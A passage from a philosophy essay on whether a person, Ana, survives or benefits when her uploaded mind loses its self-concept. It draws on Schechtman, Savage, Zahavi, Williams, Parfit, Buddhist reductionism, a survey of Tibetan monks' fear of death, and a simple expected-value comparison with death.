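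### Stories and self-directed lives

Narrative views give less weight to bare experience. On Marya Schechtman's 1996 account, Ana the person has gone by stage 5, because the mind at that stage has no sense of her life as a story. Savage describes Schechtman's 2014 view as one on which social practice helps to constitute a person. On such a view, other people can continue someone's life story when she can no longer tell it. A daughter who visits her father in a nursing home, celebrates his birthday and argues with his doctors treats his last years as part of his life. If Ana's friends did the same for her, her life could go on through stage 5. This is doubtful if everyone who knew her had died, even if her experiences were the same.

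That consequence will seem wrong to anyone who thinks survival depends on the person and not on her visitors. It is less strange if the view concerns what unifies a life for practical purposes. As Gottlieb explains, Schechtman distinguishes the being we may sensibly question about an action from the one who is to blame for it. When a mother finds a broken lamp, she first asks which child knocked it over, and only then whether that child was careless or had a seizure. A daughter may rightly pay her father's debts from his savings without thinking that he can still answer for them.

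Heidi Savage (2023) goes further in *What Matters in Survival*, arguing that we must remain persons to have what matters in survival, and that being a person requires autonomy. Autonomy here means the capacity to direct one's own life, which requires true beliefs about one's surroundings and the ability to choose means to one's ends. Ana at stage 5 might still find her way around, but she could not direct a life that she did not represent as hers.

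The first of Savage's three reasons is that a theory of what matters in the survival of persons is by definition about persons. But this only requires the theory's subject to be a person *now*, whatever she becomes later.

In the second case, someone is about to inherit millions but will first turn into a rabbit. It seems right that the rabbit will not experience the inheritance as satisfying the person's earlier wish, and that nobody would look forward to the money on its behalf. But the rabbit lacks the person's memories and wishes as well as personhood, so Parfit's relation R explains the case equally well.

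In the third case, you have a fatal brain disease and can save your mind in one of two ways. Scientists can store all of it in an immovable freezer, from which you could communicate only through a screen. Or they can compress it, losing some memories and desires, and put it into a body cloned from yours. Savage expects most people to choose the body, and infers that autonomy matters more than complete psychological continuity. But people may choose the body because life in it would be better. Someone completely paralysed by an accident has also lost much of her control, and she still has every reason to care about her own future pain. The choice is about how good each life would be, so it shows little about who has reason to care about a life as their own.

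Savage's own theory also requires a successor to be able to take over lasting facts about a person's relations to the world, such as being the sole author of a book. A successor at stage 5 could not accept credit for the book. The theory also implies that division always destroys what matters, since two people cannot both be the sole author. So for Savage, Ana's groups lost what matters at stage 3, and they lose nothing more that matters at stage 5.

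Gottlieb distinguishes the subject from the person. He imagines a machine that erases a murderer's memories and character immediately after the crime and replaces them with gentle ones. The subject is the same, but Gottlieb thinks he is not even a candidate for blame. By the same reasoning, nobody at stage 5 is answerable for Ana's promises. Gottlieb's earlier case of John in the afterlife supports fewer conclusions about Ana, because John could not use his experiences for anything, while Ana may still see a wall and steer around it.

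### Whether experience needs a minimal self

Some philosophers would say that stage 5 leaves more of a self than this discussion has allowed. Dan Zahavi, the leading defender of the *minimal self*, uses the term for the way an experience is present only to the one who has it, which philosophers call its "for-me-ness". The minimal self is neither a thing that has experiences nor a thought about oneself. On this view, consciousness without any self is impossible.

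The argument starts from Harry Frankfurt's claim, which Day and Zahavi quote, that an experience we were not aware of in any way would simply be unconscious. So every conscious experience must include some awareness of itself, however faint, and that awareness is already a form of self-consciousness. A similar idea has a long history in Buddhist philosophy. Defenders add that I know my own headache in a different way from yours, and that for-me-ness explains the difference.

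Opponents can accept most of this. *For-me-ness* grants that people experience the world from a point of view and ordinarily describe their experiences as their own, but denies that every conscious state must also include a basic feeling of "mineness". A brain can keep track of where its body is without this feeling, and people can then attribute experiences to themselves using ordinary concepts. Letheby likewise thinks for-me-ness is typical of human experience but not universal, and he says that having better access to one's own experiences doesn't require them to have a special quality.

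Gottlieb tests the first argument with an example from Ned Block. You are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill roars outside, and at noon you notice it. It seems that you heard the drill all along, although you were not aware of hearing it. If so, there can be experience without awareness of it. Defenders of Zahavi's view can answer that they mean a much more basic awareness than noticing. That answer is consistent, but it makes their claim hard to test, because a person could have the basic awareness without being able to notice or report it.

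Day and Zahavi hold that if the argument for the minimal self is correct, the minimal self belongs to every conscious state *a priori*, which means that no observation is needed to establish it. No drug report could then refute it, and the 411 reports could not confirm it either, since a defender would have interpreted any of them in the same way. Part of the dispute is about words. Millière now accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness but does not want to call this self-consciousness, whereas Letheby disagrees about the facts.

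Even if defenders of the minimal self were entirely right, that would not restore Ana's self-concept. For-me-ness doesn't represent anyone as an individual with a past and a future, so a group could have it and still be at stage 5. Every conscious being would have it, including a stranger, a replica and each of the groups, so having it would not make a group Ana. To find out whether a group was Ana, we would still have to ask which stream, memories or life it continued. The minimal self would ensure that any experience mattered to some subject, in the thin sense of being present to it. It would not settle whether that subject was Ana, or whether she could reasonably have wanted to become it.

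## Whether survival without a self is worth wanting

Suppose Ana is dying, and the only alternative the engineers can offer her is to go through all five stages. At the end there will still be experiences in her devices, but nothing there will think of itself as Ana. Should she accept?

### Williams's two conditions

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams asked what would make an endless life worth wanting. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir that keeps her body at age 42. After 300 years everything bores her, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams thought any endless life would become this boring unless the person's character kept changing, in which case they would have no reason to look forward to the later parts.

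His argument relies on two conditions, which Tanyi and Karlander (2013) set out in *Immortal Curiosity*. The first is that "it should clearly be me who lives for ever". The second is that the future life must be "adequately related" to the aims I now have in wanting to survive. Both conditions also make sense for a finite future.

The full change fails the identity condition on most theories, because Ana's groups separate at stage 3 with equal claims to be her. The engineers could prevent the separation by keeping the devices close together or running them slowly enough to stay in step. On the phenomenal continuity view, the being at stage 5 might then be Ana. Williams would probably still disagree, because he treated identity as a physical matter and her body is gone.

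The aims condition depends on what Williams called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Other desires, such as the wish to be free of toothache, are conditional on being alive. Suppose Ana wants to finish a history of her town, see her son settled, and hear more music. At stage 5 nobody can intend to finish the book. Her son may settle down whether or not she survives, and if he stood in front of her sensors, nothing there would recognise him as her son. She might still hear music, since hearing a tune does not require thinking about who is hearing it. But Williams also required that Ana be able to understand, in terms of her present character, how the later desires could be hers. By "character" he meant the projects a person takes most seriously, and the being at stage 5 has none.

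Ana might reply that she will change gradually, so that each year's desires grow out of the last year's. Tanyi and Karlander answer with Williams's later theory of reasons, on which a future character counts only if a person could reach it from her present motives by sound deliberation. Changes brought about by hypnosis, brain surgery or religious conversion do not qualify. Before his conversion, Saul could not have found a reason to go on living in the religious life he was about to lead as Paul. Ana does not lose her self-concept through deliberation either.

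She might do better by deciding one year at a time. Each year she could agree to continue because the next year would be much like the present one. Eventually, though, she would no longer understand the question, and someone else would have to answer it for her.

Stage 5 does avoid Elina's boredom, since nothing there would tire of a tune from remembering a lifetime of hearing it. A future that fails the aims condition can also still matter to Ana. Her wish to be free of pain is conditional on being alive, so it gives her no reason to enter stage 5, but if she would still exist there, it gives her a strong reason to care how stage 5 feels.

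### Parfit's consolation and the Buddhist version

Derek Parfit found it consoling to stop believing in a deep fact about identity. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his mind the walls disappeared. He came to think of his death as the fact that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways with his present ones. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, distinguishes the claim that it is rational to care less about death from the claim that reflecting on the arguments will actually make us care less.

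Even if both claims are true, they are not a good reason to choose stage 5. On Parfit's view, stage 5 preserves slightly more than death does, because the later experiences still arise from the system that produced Ana's. But the less there is to fear in death, the less reason she has to give anything up for an alternative. Parfit's other consolation concerns time. He wrote to the bereaved novelist Joyce Carol Oates that the dead are no less real for not being real now, just as people in New Zealand are no less real for not being here. If so, Ana's life will have been equally real whichever option she chooses, and this consolation gives her no reason to prefer one.

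Wilkinson reports Patrick Hummel's objection that mere redescription seems to treat language as more important than reality. Brons (2014), in *The Incoherence of Denying My Death*, accepts that reductionism brings other people closer but doubts that this is comforting. If my suffering differs less from yours, I may come to fear yours as well as my own.

Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?*, defends a more radical view, drawing on Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist philosophy. On this view, ultimate truths hold whatever our concepts and interests, while conventional truths rely on helpful fictions. Composite things do not ultimately exist. A whole cannot be identical with its parts, because it is one and they are many. Nor can it be something extra, because it seems to get all its properties from its parts and so would contribute nothing. Persons are composites,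 so they are only conventionally real. The convention is useful because a series of mental events that treats itself as one person will save for old age and avoid injury, which reduces suffering.

Mark Johnston argued that if only the facts underlying identity can matter, then by the same reasoning only the particles underlying everything can matter, and particles do not. Parfit replied that the reasoning applies only where the higher fact redescribes the lower one, as "there is a copse" redescribes a group of trees. Johnston answered that reductionism about persons is not true by definition in that way. Hidalgo thinks Johnston was right about this, but answers his original objection with the Buddhist view that the basic constituents of reality include *dharmas*, simple property-instances such as a particular warmth or a particular pain. Painful and pleasant feelings are dharmas, so on this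 view the regress stops at things that do matter, even if nobody ultimately has them.

If Hidalgo is right, the absence of a person at stage 5 is no objection to it, because the convention of personhood no longer applies and what matters is how much pleasure and pain there is. To support the value of pleasure, he asks us to imagine a life that keeps its friends, knowledge and achievements but loses all pleasure. Nearly everyone would call that life much worse, which shows that pleasure matters to a person's life. But in Ana's case the person is gone and the pleasure remains, so someone could accept Hidalgo's example and still deny that the remaining pleasure is worth anything.

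Even if it is worth something, the Buddhist view gives Ana no special reason to want it to occur in her devices. The same amount of pleasure in a newborn animal would be just as good. More experience is also not always better on this view. Buddhist writers praise the "attainment of cessation", a meditative state with no mental activity. Hidalgo suggests that this makes sense if reasons to avoid suffering outweigh reasons to seek pleasure. If so, a stage 5 with equal amounts of suffering and pleasure would be worse than death.

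### Living on in humankind or in a universal mind

Johnston later moved closer to Buddhism. According to the publisher's summary, Johnston argues in *Surviving Death* (2010) that there is no persisting self and that our identities are "Protean", meaning they can take many forms. On this view, good people therefore survive death, because they care about others' lives as they do about their own and so live on in humankind.

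Brons reconstructs the argument in four steps. Since no neutral test can decide between rival standards of identity, each community's standard is right on its own terms. Identity must then depend on people's dispositions. So a future person is me because I am concerned about him in the right way, rather than the other way round. Someone with genuine concern for all of humanity will therefore survive as long as humanity does.

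In an example of Johnston's that is close to Ana's case, a man with Alzheimer's disease learns that treatment will restore his capacity to remember but not his memories. His individual personality will be gone, yet he naturally plans for the needs of whoever wakes up. Brons replies that the man does this out of ordinary sympathy and because he knows the later man will inherit his property and obligations. He also objects that the rival standards of identity all include psychological continuity, so if there is no neutral test, only their additional requirements would depend on our dispositions. And if concern were enough for survival, a devoted nationalist would survive in the nation, which is not what Johnston meant by goodness.

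If Johnston is right, Ana could survive as the being at stage 5 by caring about it in the right way, but she could survive in the same sense by caring about her neighbours, without any engineering.

*Non-personal immortality* (Gäb, 2023) compares Arthur Schopenhauer's and William James's accounts of another kind of survival without personal identity. For Schopenhauer, everything we perceive, including our own bodies, is the appearance of a single blind striving that he called the will. Space and time divide the will into individuals only in appearance. On his view, the individual ends at death, but the will, which is what he or she really was, cannot end, just as the ocean remains when a wave disappears. Schopenhauer saw no loss in this because he thought individuality was mostly worthless.

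In an 1897 lecture, James accepted that consciousness is a function of the brain but argued that the brain might transmit consciousness, as a prism shapes light from elsewhere, rather than produce it, as a candle produces light. If brains transmit consciousness, an individual stream ends when its brain dies, but the wider consciousness that supplied it does not. James was right that changes in brain and mind would go together on either account, but his claim that transmission is simpler is doubtful. It removes the need to explain how each brain creates consciousness, but it assumes a universal consciousness that nobody has observed separately from brains.

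Gäb examines whether survival without a self is consistent, since it requires both that I cease to exist and that I do not. The contradiction disappears if the person ends while a non-personal consciousness continues, but consciousness seems to be consciousness *for* someone. Wolfgang Fasching answers that this "someone" is the same in every stream of consciousness, so there has only ever been one subject. Gäb replies that death would then either turn me into somebody else, in which case I have not survived, or show that I was everyone all along, in which case the survival is personal.

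Stage 5 is easier to make sense of, because a conscious subject need not be a person. The undivided Ana's last experiences could belong to a subject that is not a person, without her merging into anything. Whether that subject is Ana depends on whether the phenomenal continuity view is correct, not on whether a universal mind exists.

Gäb's doubts about whether non-personal survival is desirable still apply. Other people's consciousness will continue after my death on any view, and I do not call that my immortality. Gäb suspects that calling individuality worthless is sour grapes. Ana can answer that the experiences at stage 5 would flow directly out of hers, unlike her friends' experiences. Schopenhauer's and James's views don't support this answer. If either is right, what survives of her will survive ordinary death too, so the engineers' procedure offers her nothing more.

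### Who would benefit

The simplest argument against accepting the change is that nobody would be left to benefit. One test is to ask Ana beforehand whether she has a selfish reason to pay to prevent severe pain at stage 5. If she would pay no more than to spare a stranger, she does not regard that future as hers, and its pleasures should not attract her either. If she would pay much more, it is hard to see why the pain should count for her but the pleasure should not.

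Pleasure without a self-concept seems to be a real but limited good, because it lacks what pride, love and hope add to an adult's happiness. Someone could defend treating pain and pleasure differently by saying that pain is bad just by being felt, while pleasure is good only for someone who can value it or fit it into a life. That view is less plausible, because it would make a baby's enjoyment of a warm bath worthless to the baby.

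A different objection is that Ana's projects and relationships would end. Wilkinson cites Niko Kolodny's view that love is based on ongoing relationships between particular people with a shared past. Ana's son could visit her devices for the rest of his life, but he could not have an ongoing relationship with someone who no longer knew she was anyone. He might find it harder to grieve than if she had died. The objection gives Ana a strong reason to prefer ordinary survival. It gives her less reason to prefer death, which ends the same projects and relationships, although her son's distress could still make death preferable.

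The remaining objection is that the offer attracts Ana only because she imagines it wrongly. Brons argues that nobody can imagine their own absence, because we put our present selves into any situation we imagine. When Ana pictures a quiet, warm light, she also pictures herself enjoying it and feeling relieved that she did not die, but there would be no such relief at stage 5. This is a good reason to distrust the attraction, though it doesn't show that the future has no value, since a warm feeling may remain without the relief. People make the same mistake about death when they picture it as lying in the dark, and correcting that mistake makes death look better. So Ana has to correct both pictures before she compares them.

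### The Tibetan monks and the fear of death

Ana might hope that if she stopped believing in a lasting self, she could face either future calmly. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected people who deny that a self persists to fear death less, as Buddhist teaching and Parfit both suggest. To test this, they surveyed monastic Tibetan Buddhists in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

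Participants rated how connected they were to their future selves, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. They rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7 and ticked the thoughts that helped them cope with death. The last column gives their average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with four statements, for example that dying within a year is frightening because of the "destruction of the self".

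| Group | Connection with future self | Belief in a core self | Copes by thinking that no self persists | Fear of losing the self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 0% of Christians, 9% of the nonreligious | 3.11 for Christians, 3.33 for the nonreligious |
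| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | Not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, and every one of them gave the lowest possible rating for connection with themselves in five years. Yet they feared losing the self far more than any other group did. On the full fear-of-death scale, which also covers fears such as punishment after death and the effect on one's family, they scored about the same as most other groups.

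Nichols and colleagues also described a medicine that could give either a dying participant six more months of life or a stranger with the same disease a different amount of time. Among the monastics, 72 per cent would keep the medicine even if it would give the stranger more than five years. The figure was 34 per cent for Hindus, 31 per cent for nonreligious Americans and 26 per cent for American Christians.

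Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics' explicit belief had not displaced a deeper feeling of being the same individual, which memories of their own past keep producing. Buddhist philosophers similarly think that argument can remove a doctrine about the self, but only long meditation can remove the instinctive attachment to a self. None of the participants was a long-term meditator, so the survey did not test the people Buddhists would most expect to have lost the fear.

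Other explanations are possible. Wilkinson suggests that regular meditation on dying may keep death vivid. *Death and Happiness*, on Tibetan practice, describes practitioners who fear death because they understand it closely and who use the fear to gain insight. The monastics may also have misread the questionnaire. On the fear scale, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", the reverse of the scale for belief in a core self, and the researchers flipped the answers afterwards. If the monastics read the fear scale backwards, their true average would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the medicine task, which did not use that scale, also suggests that they were strongly attached to their own lives.

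The survey compares groups that differ in many ways besides their beliefs about the self, so it cannot show that denying the self *causes* fear. It is still good evidence that accepting the doctrine does not reliably remove fear, so Ana shouldn't count on philosophical argument to calm her while she waits. At stage 5 itself, she could not fear losing her self in this sense, because nothing there would represent a self to lose.

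### Choosing a state one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices whose outcomes we cannot know from experience until we have made them. In one example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love their new lives, but that you can't understand this while you are human. Becoming one would teach you something you could learn in no other way and would change what you care about. Paul argues that you therefore cannot choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each future and judging how good it would be for you. You can instead choose based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

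Stage 5 is a more extreme case than the vampire. A vampire remembers being human and can decide that the change was worth it, whereas the being at stage 5 cannot compare its life with Ana's or regret her decision. Paul's solution is unavailable for the same reason, because an unfamiliar experience would occur but nobody could think, "So this is what it is like." Tanyi and Karlander believe that curiosity could keep an immortal person interested in living for ever, but Ana's curiosity about stage 5 would disappear before anything could satisfy it.

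Testimony would not help much either, since people who lose their sense of self on a drug regain it before they report.

But Ana does not need to know everything about stage 5 to compare it with death. Assuming that death ends all experience, it would not feel like anything, so she mainly needs to know whether the experiences at stage 5 would be good or bad on balance. She can know that agony would be bad without knowing what else it would be like. While she can still report her feelings, the engineers could record which states of her devices go with pain and which with pleasure, and look for the same states later. This evidence would be imperfect, because losing the self-concept might change what those states feel like. A reversible trial would be a better test if some memory of it survived.

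### Three standards for accepting

"Acceptable" could mean that the change is as good for Ana as ordinary survival, that it is only better for her than death, or that the resulting experiences are good in themselves, although Ana has not survived and gains nothing. Facts about the final state matter differently under each standard.

| Fact about stage 5 | As good as ordinary survival | Better for Ana than death | Good in itself, without survival |
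|---|---|---|---|
| The experiences are mostly pleasant | Not enough, since a happy stranger's life is pleasant too | Yes, if that future counts as hers to any degree | Yes, if pleasure without a person has value |
| They include severe, lasting suffering | No | No, and it may be much worse than death | No |
| The engineers can restore her self-concept and memories | Possibly, if stage 5 is like a long illness from which she recovers | A strong reason to accept, if she is likely to recover | Matters only through its effects on later experience |
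| Many of her memories and preferences remain | Brings it closer, but her projects still end | Strengthens her reason to care, whether the experiences are good or bad | Makes no difference in itself |

With her self-concept permanently gone, stage 5 is not as good as ordinary survival. It fails Williams's aims condition, and few of the psychological connections that Parfit valued remain. Only someone who cares solely about the continuation of experience could find it equally good.

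Whether stage 5 is better for Ana than death depends on two quantities. Let *v* be the value of the experiences at stage 5, positive if they are good on balance and negative if they are bad. Let *w* be the weight she should give them, from 0 for a stranger's future to 1 for her own ordinary future. Their value to her is *w* × *v*, and the value of death is 0. For any *w* above 0, stage 5 is better than death if *v* is positive. The size of *w* matters when she has another option. Suppose the engineers could instead give her one more ordinary year. She should prefer that year to 1,000 equally pleasant years at stage 5 if *w* is below 1/1,000.

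She also has to consider the risk that *v* is negative. Suppose there is a probability *q* of a bad outcome with value −*s*, and otherwise a good one with value *g*. Accepting is better than death only if (1 − *q*)*g* > *qs*, which means *q* < *g*/(*g* + *s*). If the bad outcome would be three times as bad as the good one would be good, she should refuse unless the risk is below one in four. In a state that might last thousands of years, the worst outcomes could be far worse than that, and she should then accept only if the risk is very small.

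Even if Ana gives the later experiences no weight as her own, it might still be good for them to exist. But the engineers could create equally good experiences in beings unconnected with her, and beings with projects and friendships might have better lives. So the value of the later experiences would give her the kind of reason she might have for giving to charity.

Ana's decision therefore depends heavily on whether someone could detect suffering and stop it. The being at stage 5 could not ask anyone to switch it off, and if its groups were spread between stars, help would arrive years late. Before the change began, Ana would need to place a way to detect and end suffering beside every group.
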